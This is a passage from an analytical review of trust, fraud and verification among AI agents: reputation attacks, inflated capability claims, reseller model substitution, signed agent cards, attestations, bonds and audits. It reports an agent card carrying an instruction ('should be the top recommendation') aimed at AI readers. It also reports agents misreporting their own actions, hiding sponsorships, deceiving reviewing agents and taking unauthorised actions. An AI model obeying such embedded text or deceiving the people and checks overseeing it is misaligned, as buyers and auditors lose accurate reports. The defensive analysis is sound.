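In these tests, honest agents that did well at note-taking also tended to do well at phone tasks, so the borrowing is reasonable. But if an agent has never tried a phone task, n₁ is zero and the formula reduces to s₂. One perfect note-taking task then gives it a perfect estimate for phone tasks, however small β is. Xia and Wang simulated such an agent with no ability at phone tasks, and it outranked all the honest ones. The gap in true ability between the chosen agent and the best one available rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1.

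The signed references that Tomašev and colleagues suggested wouldn't have stopped this attack, because every entry in the agent's record was true. Limiting the number of note-taking tasks wouldn't have helped either, since one was enough. The only defence that worked was ignoring related skills until the agent had attempted at least one phone task.

An attacker can get past this rule by attempting a phone task and failing. With β at 0.1, 64 perfect note-taking tasks then count as 6.4 phone tasks, and the estimate is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to win again. At one cent per task, the 64 tasks cost 64 cents, although Xia and Wang consider this approach expensive for the attacker. Requiring two phone tasks would only double the cost.

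Their results also apply only to work that a program can check. For writing or translation, scores depend on customers' opinions, so fake customers become a problem again.

### What honest newcomers pay

Path-based systems can exclude honest newcomers completely, which goes further than the distrust Friedman and Resnick described. Anduin gives a new provider no score until someone connected to the buyer has paid it, and it gives a new buyer no recommendations. Established agents can also lack a path to each other. All 813 buyers in the test had a payment history and went on to choose a provider with at least two customers, but Anduin had no path to that provider for 9.3% of them.

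In AgentValve, a new provider can pay a non-refundable fee of $50 for a link worth $50 from one of a few agents that the system trusts from the start. This removes the profit from a simple identity reset, since a fraudster who steals $50 and leaves has only recovered the fee. But to take on a $500 job, an honest newcomer must either pay $500 first or work its way up through smaller jobs.

The path limits also block payments between honest agents when there are too few links. Zhang and colleagues built a test network from real Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and 1,628 links. Of 100 sample payments, 44 could not be made through any combination of paths, although every buyer had some connection to the seller. Only half of the payments went through under the loosest limits they tested on the length and number of paths. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links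 each, all payments went through. The limits should therefore block a smaller share of honest payments as agents trade more, but a newcomer still has to get its first link.

Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of providers. Whoever keeps the list then decides which new providers those buyers can find.

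## False claims about what an agent can do

When agent A has no useful record of agent B, it may have little to go on except B's capability claim. Suppose B's operator advertises that B reads 95% of invoices correctly, and the true figure is 85%. The claim is false, but it is a lie only if somebody knew that. (An operator may also understate an agent's ability, for example when a high test score would bring tighter limits.)

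### Whose lie it is

The false figure may come from honest overconfidence. Perhaps B's operator asked the model how well it reads invoices and published the answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such answers are. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent running the same model then reviewed each attempt and estimated the chance that it had succeeded.

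| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

When told to look for bugs, reviewers rated 45% of failed attempts at least 70% likely to succeed, down from 72%. But GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad work, so it got no better at telling them apart.

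These models are about a year old, but newer tests find the same tendency. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a November test of agents that act in a physical or simulated space, found that all eight models were generally more confident than accurate. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent doing machine-learning research described its system as "in strong state" when it was scoring about 17 against a baseline of 3,395.

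An operator is careless if it publishes a model's assessment of its own abilities without testing it, and reckless if it knows how unreliable such assessments are. An overconfident claim of this kind is not a lie, because nobody involved believes it is false.

If the operator instead tested B, measured 85% and advertised 95%, it lied. Responsibility is less obvious when a language model writes the advertisement, since models under competitive pressure invent product features even when told to be honest. The operator may not know that the features are invented, but it chose the model and published the text.

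An outsider can often tell that a claim is false without learning why. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code. The two did not match in 9.93% of cases, and overclaiming was a prominent problem. For example, a tool's description might offer to search local and cloud files when its code searches only local ones. The developer might have written that description to attract users, or might have planned a cloud search and never finished it.

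A claim can also become false after it is made. B may have read 95% of invoices correctly until an update to its model made it less accurate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for networks of agents, lets a provider change its model without changing the version number of the advertised capability, as long as the behaviour stays compatible. If B's operator rents the model from a developer, the operator may not notice the decline. Nobody has lied at that point, but if the operator learns of the decline and leaves the old figure up to keep its customers, it commits fraud by concealing the truth.

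In covert substitution, the false claim concerns which model does the work. Suppose B's operator advertises that B runs on Claude Opus 5 and buys access through a reseller, which quietly sends the requests to a cheaper model. B's operator is repeating a falsehood in good faith, and if anyone is lying, it is the reseller or the reseller's own supplier. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that substitution may result from a configuration mistake or cost control as well as from misrepresentation, and that it may affect every request or only a fraction. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a provider may reroute requests when its servers are overloaded. Rerouting may be well meant, but a provider that knowingly charges for one model and supplies another without disclosing it is deceiving its customers. A provider can also supply the right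 model but have it reason for less time than the customer paid for, which is the subject of *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026).

### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof argued that hidden defects could ruin the market for used cars, because sellers of good cars would not accept the price buyers would pay for a car of unknown quality. Mittal (2026) applies this argument to AI agents in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*.

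Suppose a correct job is worth $100 to a buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing. Half the agents on offer are good and do 92% of jobs correctly. The other half are poor and do 55% correctly. A good agent costs its operator $80 a job to run, and a poor one costs $30. The argument has four premises:

1. Quality is hidden. The operator knows which kind of agent it has, but the buyer doesn't.
2. Claims are free. The operator of a poor agent can advertise 92% as easily as the operator of a good one.
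3. Buyers pay for the average. The average agent gets 73.5% of jobs right, so nobody will pay more than $73.50.
4. Good providers leave, because $73.50 doesn't cover their $80. Only poor agents remain, and the price falls to $55 at most.

Buyers would have paid up to $92 for a good agent, so both sides lose. Mittal describes a second route to the same result, in which good providers stay in the market but stop spending on quality because it earns them nothing. In Mittal's simulation, where half the providers start out reliable, nearly all of them stop investing within a few rounds. The simulation contains no language models and uses the argument's assumptions, so it illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

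The first premise is much weaker for agents than for cars, because agents are easy to test. A can send B 20 old invoices whose contents it already knows and require at least 16 correct readings. A good agent passes this test 98% of the time and a poor one 2% of the time. But A would need about 2,200 invoices to tell an agent that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. Some work, such as writing legal opinions, can't be tested this way because the buyer may not find out for years whether it was sound. A provider can also change an agent after the test.

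Claims about what an agent can do are free to make. Mittal finds that the standard descriptions of MCP tools and A2A agents explain how to use a skill but have no fields for its reliability, the evidence behind it or the date when the claim should expire. An operator that makes a false claim may still lose A's future business, unless it plans to return under a new name.

A buyer can pay only for correct results, start with small jobs, or give the same job to two agents and compare their answers, rather than paying every agent a price based on average quality. Someone who buys a car once every ten years has few such options, but software can use them on every purchase.

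Whether good providers leave depends on their costs. If a good agent cost $60 a job to run, its operator would still profit at $73.50 and have no need to leave. The premise also requires operators to know how good their agents are. Mittal treats honest overconfidence as part of the lemons problem, but an operator that can't tell whether its agent is better than average has no reason to hold out for a better price. Mittal offers no evidence that good agents are leaving any real market.

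The lemons argument is therefore persuasive for rare, expensive work that buyers can't check, especially when sellers can easily change names, but it has little relevance to tasks like reading invoices.

### When buyers believe the claims

The buyers in the lemons argument are at least sceptical enough to ignore free claims. Software that ranks agents by their advertised quality can do worse than that, as Prakash showed in March 2026 with a simulation of ten agents. Their true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported it almost exactly, while three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. The software chose an agent for each of 100 tasks by three methods:

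| How the software chose | Average quality of the work |
|---|---|
| Highest self-reported quality | 0.55 |
| At random | 0.68 |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 |

Prakash calls the result a provenance paradox, because extra information about quality made the choice worse. It follows from the set-up, in which the three highest claims all came from dishonest agents of low or middling quality, so software that always picked the highest claim never picked an honest agent. The figure of 0.95 is a best case, because the simulation gave the software each agent's true quality, whereas a real verifier would make mistakes.

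Prakash tested 36 configurations, varying the number of agents, the share of dishonest ones and how much they exaggerated. The paradox, that choosing by self-reported quality is worse than choosing at random, appeared in only 10 of them, mostly where at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their exaggeration was moderate or large. When exaggeration is small, the highest claim may still come from a good agent. Choosing by verified quality gave the best results in every configuration.

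The check with real models is too small to add much. It had ten reasoning tasks and three candidates: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality, so it got all the work. Its answers scored 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for random choice. Choosing by verified quality also scored 9.30, no better than random choice. Claude Sonnet judged the answers and was also the candidate that the verified method always chose.

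Whatever the exact numbers, software that sends every job to the agent with the highest claimed ability will give the work to the operator most willing to exaggerate.

### Errors along a chain

Misjudging one agent matters more when agents hire one another. Suppose A hires B to extract the obligations from a contract, B hires C to summarise them, and C hires D to resolve the cross-references. Each agent is right 85% of the time, and an error by any of them spoils the final document. If they fail independently, the chance that the document is right is

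0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

If all three had advertised 95%, A would have expected 0.95³, or about 86%. Three exaggerations of ten percentage points each combine into an error of about 24 points by the end of the chain. No agent reports a problem, because each receives a plausible answer and passes on another.

The 61% figure assumes that the agents fail independently. The document is right 85% of the time if all three fail on exactly the same contracts, but only 55% of the time if their failures never coincide. Agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes a chain of them more reliable than the multiplied figure but makes a second agent's opinion less useful. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the three models forecast success or failure before the tasks began, and their forecasts agreed on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

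Checking the work between steps helps. Mittal's formula for an agent that is right with probability r, followed by a check that catches and corrects a share v of its errors, is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

If a check catches half the errors at each of the three steps, each step's reliability rises from 85% to 92.5%, and the reliability of the whole chain rises from 61% to 79%. A check by another overconfident model may catch far fewer than half.

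### Why a signed agent card can still be false

A2A agents publish their capability claims in agent cards, which have 14 possible fields, eight of them required. Some fields, such as the agent's web address, are for software. Others, such as the agent's name and the description of each skill, are free text that a language model reads when it decides which agent to hire.

The publisher can sign the card. According to an Agentic AI Foundation guide, the publisher's software first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, so that the same content always produces the same text. It then signs that text with the publisher's private key. A's software puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the publisher's public key and checks that the signature matches.

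This prevents some serious attacks. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that someone who can alter an unsigned card could redirect A's requests to another computer, remove a login requirement or add capabilities the agent lacks. Signing and checking are both optional, and the protection works only if both sides use it.

A valid signature covers the claim "reads 95% of invoices correctly" in the same way that it covers the web address, and the software that checks the signature never tests B on an invoice. The signature is valid even if the operator lied or was mistaken about the figure, and it stays valid if B's model gets worse after signing. An attacker who has taken over the operator's systems, including its key, can sign a new false card.

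In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) looked for agent cards at 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Two of the researchers read each card and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent with "94.7% accuracy" and included the statement that the agent "should be the top recommendation". A person would read this as advertising, but a language model choosing an agent might follow it as an instruction.

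The researchers judged only the wording of the cards, so their figures don't show how many of the 310 agents could do what they advertised. Their detector, a separate language model that reads each card before the buyer's agent does, has the same limitation. With GPT-5.5, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it caught all 28 but also flagged nearly half of the benign cards. Neither version could detect a modest, plainly worded claim of 95% from an agent that manages only 85%.

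### Paying for one model and getting another

Model substitution is the best-documented kind of false capability claim, because auditors can compare a reseller's answers with those of the real model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of model access whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited three of them between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each.

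Their main method was fingerprinting, in which an auditor sends a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of the 24 services, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and another three matched the right model unusually poorly. On test services whose true model the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest samples and missed 5% of substitutions. A 3% false alarm rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 honest services, compared with the 11 mismatches found.

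The fingerprints are better evidence that a service differed from the advertised model than of which model it actually ran. At two resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet its scores on a mathematics competition were only two to eight percentage points below those of the real GPT-5, which is surprisingly close for a model that small. The substitute may have been a stronger model missing from the researchers' library.

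A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee that a resold model will perform as well as the original either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They did not establish what any reseller intended, and their results don't apply to the 14 resellers they left out of the audit.

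Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers*, an audit published in November. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and quality, but both samples are small. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of reseller and model after 11 to 18 days, the verdict changed for seven of them. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a reseller will stay honest.

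Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, when the cheaper GPT-6 Luna gave a quarter of the answers instead of GPT-6 Astra, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test designed for this problem. It needs only the text of the provider's answers and a copy of the advertised model. The auditor runs each answer through that copy and measures how surprising each word or part of a word is, meaning how low a probability the model gave it. The answer's score is

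z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A score above 3 means that the advertised model would rarely have written the answer. But honest providers run the same model with different settings, which can make all the answers more or less surprising. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random the output is. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the average score of the whole batch is closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many. For short answers from one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200.

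On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. To measure detection, the researchers mixed in real answers from cheaper models. When 10% of the answers were replaced, a test using 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in requests and took a few minutes of computing. But when the answers were long, the test rarely detected one substitute, the previous version of Qwen running on its developer's own platform. Even when that model supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it at most 7% of the time.

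The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so an outside auditor can't use it on GPT-6 or Claude. For those models, an auditor has to compare the reseller with the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Substitutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | A library of known models | 95% | 3% |
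| Surprise scores (Mei and colleagues) | A copy of the advertised model | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% |
| Questions at the edge of knowledge (*KBF*) | Access to the official service | All 155 that would save the provider money | None in 16 |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tested complete replacement, which is easier to catch than replacement of one answer in ten. *KBF* was also tested on only sixteen honest services, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

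A dishonest provider can adapt to any of these tests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the real model. Auditors can make this harder by using questions that look like ordinary requests. Text alone may not reveal subtle changes. Cai and colleagues trained software to tell models from their compressed versions, which are cheaper to run, but it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. They suggest secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, but this works only if the provider installs it.

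### Tests, attestations, logs and bonds

A's simplest protection is to set test tasks with known answers, like the 20 invoices. A should mix them with real work so that B's operator can't easily recognise them, and keep sending them to find out if B gets worse. Writing good tests takes effort, and it is wasteful for every buyer to test every agent separately.

With attestation, each buyer doesn't have to test B separately. A third party tests B once and signs a statement of the result, which B can show to any buyer. The sample attestation in *AgentDID* (2026) gives an overall score of 0.785 on a named version of a public benchmark, scores for separate skills, a fingerprint of the test data and a link to the full report. A buyer could see that the agent scored 0.82 for planning but only 0.68 for operating a computer. The sample doesn't record which model the agent was running, so a buyer couldn't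 tell whether the score was out of date. Mittal would add the model version and an expiry date, perhaps 30 days after the test, and would cancel the attestation whenever the model changes.

Zhang and colleagues found resellers displaying "model verification passed" badges on their own pricing pages. Unless an independent tester has signed the result, such a badge is just another claim that a reseller can make whether or not it is true.

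For an attestation to separate good agents from poor ones, getting it must cost an incapable agent more than it gains. Let g be the extra income an agent earns when buyers believe it is capable. Let c_H be what a capable agent spends to get the attestation and keep it, and c_L what an incapable one spends. Mittal's condition is then

c_H ≤ g < c_L

A high enough test fee can make an attestation of ability worth pursuing for a capable agent but not for an incapable one. Suppose the attestation is worth $1,000 and requires 16 correct answers out of 20. An agent that is right 55% of the time passes about once in 53 attempts. At $5 an attempt, it can expect to spend about $265 before it passes, so it profits by retaking the test. At $19 an attempt, it would spend slightly more than $1,000, while an agent that is right 92% of the time would usually pay $19 once. Limiting repeat attempts would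 also deter the incapable agent.

B's operator could defeat this arrangement by renting an excellent model for the day of the test, passing at the first attempt for $19 plus a few cents, and going back to a cheap model afterwards. The arrangement must therefore make it expensive for an incapable agent to keep up the pretence, not just to pass once. That requires unannounced tests during ordinary work and a real loss when the agent fails one.

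A public log of attestations can expose some kinds of cheating. Mittal borrows the idea from the web, where the companies that vouch for websites' identities record each certificate in public logs that nobody can edit undetected, so a website's owner can spot a false one. A log of agents' test results would let anyone see that an attester had given 50 agents the same score. To expose an agent that failed 52 times before passing, the log would have to include failures as well. The registry in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) logs evidence that an agent registered its key, which helps establish the agent's identity but doesn't show a buyer how skilled it is.

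Bonds on claims raise c_L directly. A false claim about reliability is harder to identify than a broken spending limit. Mittal suggests that an agent could forfeit its stake after a confirmed wrong answer, but an agent that truthfully claims 95% accuracy will still get one job in 20 wrong on average. Suppose B instead loses the bond if it makes three or more errors in 20 jobs. An agent with 85% accuracy would have a 60% chance of losing the bond, but one with 95% accuracy would still have a 7.5% chance. Using more jobs would distinguish the two more reliably. A bond is still useful against honest overconfidence because it gives an operator a reason to test its agent before publishing a figure.

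### Who checks the attester

One objection to attestation is that A must trust the attester instead of B's operator, and the attester might be careless or take a bribe. Mittal gives three replies.

An attester should publish evidence that others can check. If it releases the test, the settings and a signed record of the answers, anyone can repeat the test and expose an invented result. A buyer that trusts no attester can go back to setting its own tests, which is slower and more expensive but still works. Attesters can post bonds too, and buyers can compare each attester's scores with the results they later get, so that trust finally rests on work the buyers have seen for themselves.

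Mittal concedes that an attester and a provider can still profit from colluding until buyers notice, that repeating tests costs money, and that a public record won't reveal a biased choice of questions. Letting other people repeat a test also conflicts with the need to surprise the agent. They can repeat it only if it is public, but then B's operator can prepare for it or recognise it. An attester could publish each test after using it and write a new one for the next round, but it would have to keep paying for new tests.

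The second and third replies work best where buyers can judge the results themselves. A company that processes thousands of invoices can soon tell whether an attester's scores are accurate, but it could also have tested the agents itself without much trouble. Someone who wants a single legal opinion needs an attester much more but has no good way to check its scores.

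## Deliberate fraud and concealment

To show that agent B's operator defrauded agent A, a lawyer would normally have to prove four things:

- a false statement, or the concealment of a fact that the operator had a duty to disclose
- intent, meaning that the operator knew the truth, or didn't care about it, and wanted to influence A
- reliance, meaning that A acted on the statement or the silence
- loss, meaning that A ended up worse off as a result

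Suppose B reports that it compared ten providers and chose the cheapest, when it had looked at only one. The report is false, but that alone doesn't make it fraud. If that provider happened to be the cheapest, A lost nothing. If A's software pays every invoice under $500 without reading reports, A didn't rely on this one. And if B's operator didn't know that B invents comparisons, it is hard to find anyone who intended to deceive A.

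### Whose intent

Intent is difficult to locate because a model wrote the report, an operator deployed the model, and often another company developed it.

If the operator instructed B to invent the comparison, the intent is the operator's, and the model is not guilty because it is only the tool the operator used.

The intent may instead be the developer's. A developer could train a model to favour a business partner's services, which would make the operator a victim too. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. They did this by omitting information and framing the choice, without explicitly lying.

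B might also deceive without anyone having asked it to. It might write that it compared ten providers simply because reports of this kind usually contain such a sentence. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. The researcher might have relied on this false assurance, but the agent apparently had no representation of the difference between the file and the session text.

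Other unrequested deception looks more purposeful. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), cites an August report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions, including attempts to deceive real people, in 19 of 122 test cases. Many models in the promise-breaking experiments also made announcements they already planned to break.

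Whether a model can have intent in the legal sense is unsettled. Kolt points out that researchers can't yet reliably determine what an AI agent "knows", or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. A court could avoid this problem by holding the people behind the software to an objective standard, an approach Kolt credits to Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin. The court would ask whether the operator took reasonable care, and wouldn't need to find a state of mind in the model.

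The distinction matters for control because a penalty on the operator deters only deception that the operator ordered or could have prevented. An operator can also move from one group to the other. The deception becomes the operator's choice if customers complain that B invents comparisons and the operator leaves B running because the comparisons please other customers.

Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful output could result from too little testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off. Outsiders cannot tell which without internal logs or the developer's instructions to the model.

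### A fraud that breaks no limit

Someone might argue that limits, commitments and reputation are enough to deal with fraud:

1. Action limits block anything outside B's authority.
2. Where limits don't reach, B makes commitments and forfeits a bond if it breaks one.
3. Customers remember B's conduct, so a cheat loses future business.
4. B's operator therefore loses more from fraud than it gains.

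This argument is persuasive for crude frauds. If B takes $500 and delivers nothing, A notices within hours, can prove it, and never hires B again.

But suppose B spends the $500 on computing from a seller, S, that secretly belongs to B's operator. The same computing costs $300 elsewhere. S delivers it before midnight, and it works perfectly. The operator keeps the extra $200.

No action limit blocks this purchase, because B bought computing, spent no more than $500 and met the deadline. The logs accurately record all of it. With a cap of $350, the operator could have taken only $50, but A would need to know the market price in advance to set that cap, and finding a good price was part of B's job. A list of approved sellers that excluded S would also help.

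B hasn't broken its commitment either, since it promised only to stay within A's limit. A could ask B to promise the best price, but sellers differ in speed and reliability, so B's operator could always defend its choice. A more useful promise would be that neither the operator nor anyone connected with it receives anything from the seller. If any of them did, the promise would be plainly false. This wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, but the fraudster would have to lie rather than stay silent. That could matter in court, because silence is usually fraud only if the silent party had a duty to speak.

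As in the earlier calculation, a bond behind that promise must be at least the gain from a breach divided by the chance that A proves it. If A would prove one such purchase in 20, the bond must be at least $4,000, or eight times the spending limit.

Reputation is the least effective of these controls, because A got the computing it asked for, on time and within budget, and so records a success. Each fraudulent purchase therefore improves B's record and helps B's operator find more customers to cheat.

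The argument fails because bonds and lost business only punish fraud that someone discovers, which in this case requires comparing prices. Computing is a standard product, so A's software could get a second quote for every purchase at almost no cost. A has to choose the other sellers itself, because B's operator could set up several more shops that all charge $510.

A high price still doesn't prove fraud, because an honest agent with a poor search method could also have paid $500 and left the same log. A patient operator can also take less each time, keeping each price within the normal range. Suppose honest purchases of this kind average $300, with a standard deviation of $60. A single purchase at $340 is unremarkable. Over 25 purchases, however, the standard deviation of an honest agent's average should be only about $12, so an average of $340 would be more than three standard deviations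 above normal. By then A has overpaid by $1,000 and has good evidence that something is wrong, but still no evidence that B's operator owns S.

For work without a market price, such as a market research report, A may not be able to make the comparison at all.

### What limits still achieve

A limit can contain fraud that nobody detects. As long as someone other than B's operator enforces the cap, one $500 credential can't cost A more than $500, whatever the operator intends. Bonds, reputation and lawsuits don't offer this protection because they depend on evidence.

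The bound applies to each credential, so an operator can multiply it. If one operator runs 40 agents under 40 names, and each receives a $500 credential from a different customer, the amount exposed is

40 × $500 = $20,000

before the first customer has had time to complain. If the customers issue new credentials every day and the first complaint takes three days, the exposure is $60,000. The loss from overpriced computing would be smaller, because each customer gets $300 of value for its $500. Forty such purchases would cost the customers $8,000 in total.

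The caps still greatly reduce the possible loss. If each customer's cloud account would clear a $5,000 charge, as in Windley's example, the same 40 agents could take $200,000 in a day without caps.

No single customer can reduce the $20,000 exposure, because each sees only its own $500. A marketplace that knew which agents belonged to the same operator could limit the exposure to, say, $2,000 by capping each operator's outstanding credentials at that amount, however many names the operator used. This depends on tying agents to a real person or company, and a fraudster willing to register 40 companies could still get around it.

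A spending cap limits only spending. If B sends A's customer records to S along with the computing job, the cap does not limit the harm, so A needs a separate limit on what data B can send.

### The agent's own report

The easiest way for A to learn what B did is to ask B. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied how often users complain that such answers are wrong. They collected 163,487 posts about AI agents written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to search the posts for cases where an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect, and found 6,623 reports of failures in 4,367 posts.

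Of these reports, 679 (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting its own actions. For example, one agent reported updating 15 files, but its user later discovered that it hadn't updated one of them. Other users complained that agents misdescribed their tools, the state of the system or the sources they cited. With these included, misrepresentation accounts for 17.3% of the reports.

The 10.3% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions across all their jobs, and Mittal and colleagues don't claim that it does. People are more likely to post about failures that are unusual or annoying, and they can only post about those they notice. The communities focused on coding were among the largest and most active, so other kinds of work are probably underrepresented. Mittal and colleagues also compared their search with human judgments on 95 posts. Almost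 all of the failures it flagged were genuine, but it missed about a third of those that people had found.

In a second part of the study, 73 experienced users read short scenarios and rated how serious different kinds of failure were and how easy they would be to notice. The kinds they rated most serious tended to be the ones they rated hardest to notice, including misreported actions. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

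A user's post can show that a report was false but not that anyone intended it to be, so none of this is evidence of fraud. The cause makes little difference when checking B's work, though, because a report that is sometimes wrong by accident can't establish that an operator was honest, and a dishonest operator can write whatever report it likes. One participant had stopped trusting an agent's summaries of its changes and now reviews the changes directly. Mittal and colleagues recommend that the software itself provide direct evidence of what the agent did, such as screenshots or short replays.

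### Receipts and audits

A receipt is better evidence because it comes from the seller. The seller signs a statement of what it sold, when and for how much, so B can't alter the figures.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent with $10,000 to spend on 100 widgets for its principal. The agent pays the seller only $9,000, charges the principal the full amount and keeps the other $1,000. A receipt sent directly from the seller to the principal would expose the fraud, but if the agent passes on the receipts, it can leave out any that would reveal it.

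In another of their examples, a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. It buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The receipt is accurate, but the user never learns about the cheaper offer. S's receipt has the same weakness. The seller isn't independent, but A really paid the $500, so the receipt would be accurate whoever owned the shop.

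An auditor could uncover this by comparing the price with other sellers' prices, checking who owns S, and examining B's instructions and the offers it received. If B received a $300 offer and ignored it, or if its instructions name S as the preferred seller, the fraud is clear.

| What B did | B's own report | Seller's receipt | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed a purchase it never made | Confirms the purchase | Missing | Finds no purchase |
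| Paid $9,000 and billed $10,000 | Gives $10,000 | Gives $9,000 | Finds the difference |
| Overpaid the operator's own shop | Gives $500 | Gives $500 | May find the lower offers and the shared owner |
| Overpaid through poor searching | Gives $500 | Gives $500 | May find that B never saw a lower offer |

If B's operator keeps the only copy of B's instructions, it can delete the line about S before giving them to an auditor. Records therefore need to be made at the time of each action and stored where the operator can't edit them. Cheong and colleagues find that current systems mostly keep records to help developers fix bugs. These records don't let an outsider reconstruct who shaped an agent's behaviour, when, and under what constraints.

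Kolt observes that developers can make AI agents automatically record everything they do, whereas no employer has a complete log of an employee's day. An agent's written reasoning is less dependable than this record because it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the offers B received and the payments it made than to B's explanation of them.

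Audits also take time and money. Suppose A audits one purchase in ten, chosen at random, and every audit succeeds. On average, B's operator will complete ten purchases and take $2,000 before A catches it.

Another AI agent could do the checking far more cheaply, but it can also be deceived. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested this in simulated reviews of data protection, computer code and research methods. They told one agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion to win approval for something that the rules gave grounds to reject. A second agent checked the request against the relevant documents. Across the three settings, deception raised the approval rate most, by about 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion.

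The agents were instructed to deceive, so the experiment shows what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. The effects are also somewhat inflated, because an agent trying to influence the reviewer could continue after a rejection, while in the comparison runs the first decision was final. Still, a fraudulent operator would give its agent the same kind of instruction, so an automated auditor that receives B's account should get prices and receipts directly from their sources.

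### Authority in law

When a fraud is discovered, the law has to decide who pays. The rules for human agents are a useful starting point, although American law doesn't recognise software as a legal agent. Kolt uses agency law to guide the design and regulation of AI agents, but doesn't propose that courts apply it to them directly.

A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal asks for a document to reach its destination by 10 a.m. the next day, for at most $100. The Postal Service charges $75 and UPS charges $95. An agent who thinks UPS is more reliable may choose it, because the principal left that decision open. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded their authority and owes the principal $50.

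Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of a principal's own words or conduct, that an agent has authority. The principal can then be bound by what the agent does, even if it privately forbade the act. Suppose a company tells a cloud provider that an employee buys its computing but doesn't mention the employee's $500 limit. If the employee orders $620 of computing, the provider can probably make the company pay the full bill.

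By the same logic, a credential that states the limit is useful legally as well as technically. A provider that has read "up to $500" can hardly argue that it believed the buyer was authorized to spend $620. Apparent authority would not help S either, because S knows that the purchase is a fraud on A.

Agency law also forbids the purchase from S much more clearly than any action limit does. As Kolt explains, an agent must act honestly, tell the principal facts they would want to know, and put the principal's interests first. It may not secretly benefit from a deal it makes for the principal, or help the other side. A human buyer who bought from his own hidden company would break these duties even if every figure on the invoice were correct.

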